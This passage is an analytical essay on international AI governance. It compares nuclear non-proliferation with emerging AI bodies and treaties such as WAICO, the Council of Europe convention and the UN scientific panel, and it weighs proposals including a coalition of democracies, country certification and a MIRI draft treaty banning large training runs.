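In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty does not account for all of the difference. The United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, many governments never wanted the expense, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too high. But inspections gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were also going without nuclear weapons, which should have made it easier to do the same.

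The voluntary system has done worst with the states most determined to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. North Korea joined, and in 1992 IAEA samples indicated that it had made more plutonium than it declared. It later left the treaty and built bombs. The nuclear powers have cut the world's warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through separate American and Russian decisions and treaties, but none of the five that the NPT recognises has disarmed.

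Iran provides a rare test of Baruch's idea about the veto. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment site there in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement lifted them in return for limits on enrichment. Under its "snapback" clause, if a party demanded that the sanctions return, they would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto the sanctions' return.

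The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback clause, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called this legally void. Iran restricted inspections after the attacks, and at the start of 2026 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to the uranium. The clause removed the veto, as Baruch had wanted, but Russia and China could still refuse to enforce the sanctions.

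### Uranium, chips and ideas

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the inspection agency founded in 1957 more than the international ownership proposed in 1946. Both depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which the consultants considered fortunate. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials.

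Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI, and their supply is easier to control. Uranium deposits exist on every inhabited continent, whereas one Taiwanese company makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. But hospitals, banks and film studios use the same chips, so an inspector who finds a large data centre learns little about what it is used for. Spreading data centres among countries would also give less protection than spreading atomic plants, because a seized data centre can start running a new program almost at once, while Baruch thought a country that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb.

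A trained model is harder to control than plutonium because it is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. An audit can reveal a theft of plutonium because the owner's stock is short, but copying a model leaves no shortfall to find.

A fixed limit on training computation would also gradually lose its effect as methods improve. Physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA's 25-kilogram standard has remained usable for decades. In AI, better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the legal limit two years earlier with one-eighth of the computation.

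The incentives also differ. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. This helps explain why the nuclear powers could accept a treaty that left all of them armed. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The paper still presents non-proliferation as a possible foundation for governing AI, but warns that it may work less well than it did for nuclear weapons.

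AI also differs from early atomic energy in who owns and uses it. In 1946 the American government controlled nearly all the plants that the Authority would have taken over, and nobody was buying atomic power yet. Private companies in the United States and China now own many of the largest AI data centres, and more than a billion people use the AI systems that run in them.

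## Where existing AI bodies and declarations stand

No international body outside the European Union can inspect or fine an AI company. Governments have created a treaty organisation that is about to start work, a convention that still needs ratifications, a United Nations panel and forum, and a network of testing institutes. They have also signed several declarations. Nearly all of these are near the loose end of the scale, but they differ on the five questions.

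| Body | Whom its rules bind | Who decides | Who enforces | Who may leave | How the rules change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states, mainly to pay dues | A council, by consensus or else by two-thirds | Nobody | Any member, on at least a year's notice | It has no rules on AI yet |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | A conference of the parties | Each party oversees itself and reports to the others | Any party, on three to four months' notice | Every party must accept |
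| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | 40 experts write reports, and governments discuss them | Nobody | There is nothing to leave | A new General Assembly resolution |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody | The institutes, by agreement | Nobody | Any institute, at any time | The institutes agree |
| Paris Call | Nobody in law | The signers | Nobody | Any signer, at any time | A new declaration |
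| European Union, under its AI Act | Firms and member states | Governments and parliament, usually by majority | The Commission and national authorities | Any member, normally within two years of notice | A new law, or a Commission decision on some technical details |

The European Union is the exception because it already had courts, a common market and majority voting when it turned to AI, while other international efforts have had to start without them. Its Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

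### A new organisation with few duties

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

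WAICO's members are mostly in Asia and Africa. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, lists 37 of them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any EU country is on the list. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though two-fifths of each would be closer.

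The law professor Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article. It covers only civilian uses, and its purposes include wider access to AI, international cooperation and a joint response to AI's risks. The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, help members build their own expertise, and coordinate national strategies and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let the organisation prohibit anything.

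WAICO will have only two main organs, a Council in which the members make decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The only concrete duty Magliveras identifies is paying annual contributions. These follow the Universal Postal Union's scale, which sorts countries into ten classes, with a further class for the poorest. A member may leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid contributions. A member that built a dangerous AI system would not break any WAICO rule, and the organisation has no court or inspectors.

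The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Russia's government accepted it in November, as Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported on the 18th, so WAICO needs at most one more. That low threshold worries Magliveras, because a handful of states could end up running an organisation meant for dozens. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide:

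| Members | Smallest quorum | Votes needed if everyone present votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras puts the last column at one vote for 3 members and 13 for 29, but those figures are rounded down, and a two-thirds majority has to be rounded up. Abstentions could still produce the result Magliveras fears. In United Nations practice, abstaining members do not count as voting. If WAICO follows that practice, one of three members could pass a decision while another abstained and the third was absent.

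WAICO's voting rule protects its members' sovereignty less than NATO's, which gives every ally a veto. If all 38 members voted, 26 could overrule the other 12, and at a meeting with the smallest quorum, 18 votes would be enough. But governments easily give up a veto over a body that makes few important decisions. The rule would matter much more if the Council began to set standards that members had to follow, and a government thinking of joining should probably consider that possibility.

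One advantage of WAICO over the other new bodies is that it plans to give its members training, models and services. A country with few engineers and no large data centre may come to rely on these. Economists' work on clubs suggests that such benefits could later support real obligations, because a member that broke them would have something to lose. But China would supply most of the benefits, so it would have more say than the Council over when to withhold them. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

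### A binding convention with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the same day. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, points out that the convention imposes legal obligations, unlike earlier recommendations and principles, and that the negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus.

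The Council of Europe's text (2024) requires each party to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their existence. Governments must assess the risks of these systems, keep enough information for people to challenge decisions made with them, and provide a remedy when AI violates someone's rights. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. These measures must be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe, and each government assesses that for itself.

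The exemptions are wide:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law.
- It does not cover research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.
- For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

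Suppose a company spends a year training a model that could help someone design a virus. During that year, its government would have very few obligations to the other parties under the convention because the model is not yet available for use. If an army were training the model, the government would have no obligations to them under the convention.

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, a party must report on what it has done. It must also set up its own body to oversee compliance. If other parties think it has fallen short, they can raise this at the conference of the parties or negotiate. The convention has no court. Someone in a Council of Europe country could still take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, but the case would rest on the older European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States has never joined.

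None of these duties was in force in the summer of 2026. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed* explains that the convention takes effect three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it and that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) are part of a proposal for the EU to conclude the convention. This would count towards the five ratifications but not the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

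WAICO and the convention, the two treaties made specifically for AI, are both weaker than the word "treaty" suggests. WAICO requires almost nothing of its members, and the convention, which requires more, does not cover the military or most laboratory work done before a release.

### A panel of scientists and a forum for governments

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all governments. The panel's members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. They write a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue first met that July.

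Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can tell a government what to do, so there is nothing to enforce. Magliveras concludes that they cannot lead to binding rules and dismisses much of the UN's activity as "meaningless (but highly paid) discussions". This seems fair for the Dialogue so far, but it is too harsh on the panel. Governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and the race models suggest that such disagreement can by itself prevent restraint. A shared estimate from a group that includes both American and Chinese scientists could narrow that disagreement without binding anyone.

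The panel would have to persuade governments. The American government objected to the panel before it had written anything, so that government is unlikely to change course because of what the panel reports.

### Useful work without a treaty

The network of AI safety institutes has no treaty and no legal powers. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024 to bring together the government bodies that test advanced AI. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", following a change of emphasis in Washington, where the American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

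Its most useful product has been joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in test setup could change the results. In a later one, led by Singapore, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili, and found that safeguards developed mainly in English were generally somewhat weaker in the others. A third exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and focused mainly on how to test them reliably.

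A stricter agreement would need shared methods for measuring what models can do. A treaty that barred models with some dangerous ability would be hard to apply if American inspectors measured the ability one way and Chinese inspectors another. The IAEA can work with a fixed quantity of plutonium because everyone agrees on how to weigh it. No agreed measure exists yet for a model's ability to deceive its users or design a weapon, and a network of technical staff is a sensible place to develop one.

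The network can't require companies to share their models, so its institutes test those that are public or that a company chooses to share. A government can stop taking part without breaking a commitment, and the findings don't oblige anyone to fix a weakness or delay a release. China has its own association for AI safety outside the network, so the two countries with the most capable models are not developing their tests together.

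### What governments and companies have declared

Declarations are the easiest way to get rival states to agree. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to little beyond further discussion, but it recorded that the American and Chinese governments both recognised the danger. Like the Bletchley declaration, a joint statement by 21 countries in September 2026 has no legal force.

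The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. The signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

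A company that never allowed outside testing could say that such testing had never been appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more valuable, since a warning from one company can help the others immediately and the main harm to the sender is some embarrassment. But a company has the strongest reason to keep quiet about the incidents that others most need to hear about. If it does keep quiet, the other signers can complain or publish what they know.

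Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for considerably more: a global framework for managing AI risks by November 2027, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments can ignore this request without consequences. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to take it up.

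WAICO went from proposal to signature in 12 months. But the IAEA, which does have independent inspectors, opened in 1957, more than three years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it, even though most of the states concerned had no nuclear industry to protect. A framework by November 2027 is plausible if it resembles WAICO, but independent oversight of American and Chinese laboratories by then is very unlikely.

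### The case for starting light

The best reason to start with weak bodies is that strong ones don't exist and would take years to negotiate. The UN panel's members were in place within six months of the vote that created it. Negotiations on the Council of Europe convention began in 2022, and four years later the convention still wasn't binding on anyone.

An international body that starts with few powers can also gain more later. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang recommends that WAICO begin with a framework agreement and add protocols, each with its own duties, as consensus grows. The ozone treaties developed this way, from a general convention in 1985 to strict limits two years later. Huang wanted WAICO to have binding standards for high-risk AI and the authority to monitor compliance, which would make it far stronger than the organisation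 in the agreement that states signed. Some of this could still happen, because the Council may set up subsidiary bodies.

The climate treaties began the same way and did much worse. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for rich countries, in 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. A framework gives states somewhere to negotiate stricter rules, but they accept those rules only if they want them. AI looks more like climate than ozone, because the restrictions that might matter most would be expensive and the countries that would have to accept them are competing with each other.

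Huang also takes a lesson from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires a country that departs from one of the organisation's standards to notify it of the difference. Huang credits this modest rule with creating a culture of compliance, because other countries can see who is falling short. Visibility surely helps, but governments also have a commercial reason to care about what others see. Airlines need permission to land abroad, and the United States and the EU both restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight they consider inadequate. The Council of Europe convention also relies on reports, but a party doesn't lose access to anything if its report is bad.

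A third argument is that officials and scientists who work together come to trust one another, which might make a later agreement easier. This is plausible but hard to test. American and Soviet scientists met regularly during the Cold War, and some of those contacts probably helped with the 1963 test ban. So far, though, most practical cooperation on AI has been between countries that already trusted each other.

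### No common limits, and two camps

Part of the case against is that none of these bodies limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Even the EU's AI Act, by far the strictest, imposes duties for the most capable models but does not limit how capable they can be. It also exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Council of Europe convention excludes defence, WAICO is for civilian uses, and the UN's panel and Dialogue cover only non-military AI.

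These agreements exclude military AI, which is understandable because governments would have refused to sign otherwise. But the exclusion leaves out the hardest part of the problem, since a defence ministry could build the most dangerous system in the world without being subject to any of them. States are tempted to race for advanced AI largely because it might give the winner a military advantage, and even successful civilian cooperation would not change that.

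The other weakness is who belongs to what:

| Body or declaration | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 but has not ratified | Has not signed |
| UN Scientific Panel | Voted against its members | Voted for its members |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a member |
| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign |
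| Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |

None of these places a duty on both countries, and the only one both signed is a declaration that imposes no duties. Yet most of the race models treat these two countries as the players. If either would hold back only if the other did, an agreement that includes just one of them can't give it that assurance, however many other countries join.

Separate bodies could also make a later agreement harder. If WAICO's members and Western countries adopt different technical standards and tests, companies will build their products around those of their own group, and at least one group will have to change before the two sets can be merged. Officials will also have their own organisations to defend. Some people would welcome a split for strategic reasons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for a coalition of democracies that would keep a lead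 in AI and bring other countries in on its terms.

The two camps overlap, however. Kenya helped to found the network of safety institutes and also signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia signed both that agreement and the Council of Europe convention. These countries had little reason to choose between the camps, since membership requires some dues and a few reports and may bring them help from both sides. They could usefully carry test methods and standards from one group to the other. Belonging to both would become much harder if either group required its members to buy only approved chips or refuse to deal with outsiders.

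## Proposals for AI treaties and agencies

Proposals for going further than the existing AI bodies range from a club of democracies to a world government. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls for democracies to share AI technology with one another and deny it to their adversaries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries that regulate AI properly and restricting trade with the rest. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for the EU to found an organisation that licenses access to the most powerful models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs everywhere. World federalists would put the most dangerous technologies under a world government.

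| Proposal | Whom its rules bind | Who decides | Who enforces | Who may leave | How the rules change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's coalition | Member governments | The members, by a method not yet specified | Members, by withholding chips | Not specified, but members stay sovereign | Not specified |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Governments, which regulate their firms | A board with seats for leading AI states and others | Members, through trade restrictions | Any state, at the cost of market access | The organisation updates its standards |
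| EU-led organisation (Bayer) | Firms that offer access to powerful models | States, firms, researchers and civil society | A registry that can strike firms off | Not specified | Working groups revise technical rules, and states can veto basic ones |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Member states, and in practice outsiders | The United States and China, by consensus | Members, if necessary by force | Any member after 12 months, but the ban still applies to it | The United States and China, by consensus |
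| World federation (1947 declaration) | Individuals as well as states | A world federal government | Its own armed forces | No right to leave mentioned | Not specified |

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He says a country three years behind in AI could be like a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore argues that democracies should develop powerful AI first and stay ahead.

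Members of the coalition would trade advanced chips and chip-making machines freely among themselves and withhold both from adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI's biological, cyber and autonomy risks, defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonising how they approve new medicines. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression.

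The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. It would work like Nordhaus's climate club, but with a much stronger incentive to join. A country can tolerate a 4 percent tariff, but if it can't buy advanced chips, it can't build frontier AI unless it makes its own, which most countries have no prospect of doing. China is the important exception, and PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Amodei told leaders at the G7 summit in June that the arrangement should exclude it.

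This is a voluntary coalition, because each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Amodei proposes no voting rule, notice period or procedure for disputes. Events that month showed why such details matter, since a member that is home to most of the leading companies can decide a good deal without a vote. Days before the summit, the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models. President Emmanuel Macron of France arrived looking for a way to regain access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). An OpenAI executive quoted in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) described common standards as a way for other countries to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

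The summit produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that he modelled it on the organisation that American brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer, but only if governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is mandatory.

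Jordan Ryan (2026), a former United Nations official, argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the whole approach is too narrow, since a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He argues that a system to manage such risks needs verification wherever the risks are, including in countries that its members distrust. It also needs legitimacy, which requires that those who have to comply had some part in writing the rules. In Amodei's plan, developing countries appear mainly as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them exposed. Ryan would start a General Assembly process on verification, give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards, and place the power to restrict dangerous systems in a body broader than any one coalition.

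Ryan admits that verification may be very hard to negotiate. In 2001 the United States withdrew from negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. Ryan takes this difficulty as a reason to start early, but it is also a good argument for the coalition. Inspections require the consent of the country being inspected, while chips can be withheld from a country without its consent. A few democracies could begin next year, but a process open to everyone would include governments that want it to fail.

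This reply works only while the democracies have a comfortable lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A coalition with a lead that short can't slow down much for safety without losing it. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, but they don't assure Chinese leaders that anyone else will hold back, so they do little to make mutual restraint possible. Ryan is right about that gap. But the four steps don't explain why Washington or Beijing would let a broader body restrict their own systems, when the American government voted against even the membership of a scientific panel.

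### Rewarding compliance with market access

Under the certification plan, an International AI Organization would check whether a country has adequate rules and regulators, much as aviation authorities assess foreign governments' oversight of their airlines. It would not certify companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to license:

- the development of models that use more than about 10²⁴ computing operations (FLOP)
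- the firms that train models above a certain size
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

A country too poor to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its firms. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

Trade restrictions usually have their own free-rider problem, because each government would prefer that the others give up the trade. The plan addresses this by making the restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so avoiding enforcement would be harder to organise than enforcement itself.

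The same rule makes the arrangement vulnerable if an important market leaves, since others may follow. In the twenty-state example from Barrett's model, a state gains 2.5 by abandoning restraint and loses 0.2 for each member's trade barrier against it. With fourteen members, a state that left would face thirteen barriers and lose 2.6, so it would stay. If two left together, any of the remaining twelve that followed would face only eleven barriers and lose 2.2, so it would gain by leaving. The departure of one large market could do as much damage as the departure of two small ones.

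Customs officers would also have a harder job with AI than with aircraft, because a bank's customer service software might rely on an uncertified model supplied through three other companies without the bank knowing. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would need to adapt to software. Their plan leaves out military AI, which they expected to take longer to control.

An August 2023 proposal recommended using a global summit to start setting up an international AI organisation, and suggested that governments could agree on its structure within six months of the summit. The summit at Bletchley Park met that November and issued a declaration. More than three years after the proposal, nobody has founded the organisation.

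The idea has survived, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has no treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. An expert who spent years designing and evaluating FATF's standards argued in Fortune (2026) that this approach changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of ratification, and recommended it for AI.

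FATF is good evidence that rules can have force in practice without being legally binding. But its threat works because nearly every country's banks need access to the major financial centres. The American government could use a similar threat over AI against most of the world. Other governments would find it much harder to use one against the United States, which has the leading models and designs most of the chips.

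### An inspectorate for AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for an agency like the IAEA to oversee work on superintelligence, and António Guterres soon supported the idea. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described an organisation that would mainly set standards and help countries meet them, but might also take the more intrusive step of inspecting large data centres. Enthusiasm for a single agency faded within a year. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted, so far accurately, a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead, because AI raises too many different problems and the great powers are rivals.

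People still call for an international AI agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a United Nations agency, which would start with negotiations between the United States and China and open in some form by 2028. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need something like the IAEA that can react quickly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. The American government endorsed the summit's voluntary language but, as Brookings noted, continued to reject binding rules and new international bodies. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a more modest plan that would gather existing initiatives into one framework, with annexes for governments to negotiate. It would include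 shared testing of frontier models but preserve national sovereignty.

An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring enough experts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but can't verify an AI system's capabilities in the same way. An agency that had to hire people as good as those at the leading AI companies, on public salaries, would have a worse version of the recruiting problem that worried the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants. It could avoid part of this problem by counting chips and measuring computation, which are cruder indicators of danger but don't require inspectors to understand the model.

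Bayer tries to avoid the problem of state consent by regulating a bottleneck, the application programming interface (API). Most customers use powerful models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The proposed organisation would keep a registry of APIs for high-risk models, possibly under a dedicated internet domain. A provider that broke the organisation's principles could lose its place in the registry and its access keys. The mandate would cover only catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy and bias, on which governments disagree.

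States would share control with companies, researchers and civil society. A government could veto basic standards but not technical enforcement, even against its own national champion. States would therefore give up real authority, though there would be no federal courts or police.

The registry would have power only if customers or governments refused to use unregistered models. It would not cover models that people can download and run on their own machines, or those that a company or army keeps for internal use. Bayer acknowledges such gaps. They are serious for an organisation meant to prevent catastrophes, because a company's most capable model may stay in its laboratory for months before customers can use it. The scheme is better suited to policing misuse by customers than to preventing a reckless developer from losing control of its model.

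### A training ban run by two countries

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their draft in November 2025. They think that any country that built superintelligence with present methods would put everyone at risk of extinction, so their treaty has to stop it everywhere, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest reaching the full agreement in stages. The limits on training are as follows:

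| Computation used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, though officials may exempt safe uses such as medical technology |

Some developers had already exceeded the treaty's ceiling. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep running existing models, but the treaty would limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP and restrict research on better methods.

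The draft would require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have to move all such clusters to declared sites within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small firm or hobbyist could therefore stay outside the system, but could do little that the treaty forbids.

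This calculation depends on restricting research. The paper estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 81 days.

Finding hidden chips would be the weakest part of enforcing an AI agreement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight enforcement proposals. They judge that inspectors could control the chips they know about, and that governments could track new ones because so few factories make them. The search for existing hidden chips is the first measure to fail as violations require less computation. Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, over 600 times the draft's limit. Epoch AI could trace most of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner,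 but using public sources it had located the facilities that house only 15 percent of them.

A site with far fewer than 10,000 chips could still matter. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in about 28 hours, and 1,000 could do it in 12 days. They say it is unclear whether states could find a site with 1,000 chips. States would rely on sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. All of these would help, and the search would get easier if no new chips leaked out. But a government that hid a few thousand chips before the treaty began could defeat the treaty's main purpose without building anything.

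### Two vetoes and many bystanders

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its members would initially be the United States and China, and it could admit more states. The two countries would have to agree on every major decision, and either could veto proposals from the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency, an official could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

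Other members would have far less say than they do in WAICO or the United Nations. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind all of them as soon as the Council agreed on it. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized translation model might need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. Both points are reasonable and explain why the United States and China might sign, but they don't give Brazil a reason to do so.

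The two leaders could also block inspections on their own soil, because inspecting a suspicious site at short notice would require the Council's consensus. This would restore the veto that Baruch had wanted to abolish, but for two countries instead of five. The authors expect the American and Chinese intelligence services to compensate by watching each other.

Article XII goes much further, allowing a member to sabotage the computers, seize the chips or destroy the data centres of any state or other actor if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, whether or not it has joined. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. A federation can send officers into a member state because its constitution gives it that power, but the power does not extend to other countries. American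 federal marshals, for example, can arrest someone in Texas but not in Canada. The draft would leave every member formally sovereign yet authorise them to use force on the territory of states that had agreed to nothing, a power that even federations ordinarily lack.

Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers already disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first. A training run is not an attack in any ordinary sense. The government behind it may be trying to cure cancer and may believe its system is safe.

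If the proposal's claim about extinction is correct, non-members' lack of consent is a weak objection. Few people would let a neighbour burn down the street because he had never signed a fire code. But the neighbour can go to an independent court, whereas the United States and China would both write and interpret this treaty. Governments that doubt the extinction claim would see two nuclear powers forbidding everyone else to do what those powers had already done. Many governments already make a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it does not bind non-members.

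The paper says force should be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, unless time is too short. It must be proportionate and must not serve as a pretext for annexation or a change of government. The attacker has to explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. The paper argues that states attack dangerous programmes anyway, as the strikes on Iran in June 2025 showed, and that writing the conditions down makes both deterrence and restraint more reliable, partly because a government might never build a data centre if it knew the centre would be destroyed.

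However, a member may act before the Council has ruled on the evidence, and evidence can be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The Council would review an attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Members would promise not to retaliate for legitimate strikes, but that promise would not cover countries outside the treaty.

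Threats of force would also be least credible against the great powers, where the danger was greatest. The members could bomb a data centre in a small country. But if China became convinced that the United States was secretly training a superintelligence, it could not get the Council to act, and it would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and doing nothing. Cyberattacks might be a middle option, since they can disable equipment without killing anyone, but a government that discovered one might retaliate before it knew whether a missile strike would follow. The treaty depends on the two great powers restraining themselves, so the inspections, which they can veto, matter more than their threats of air strikes.

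### World federalists and dangerous discoveries

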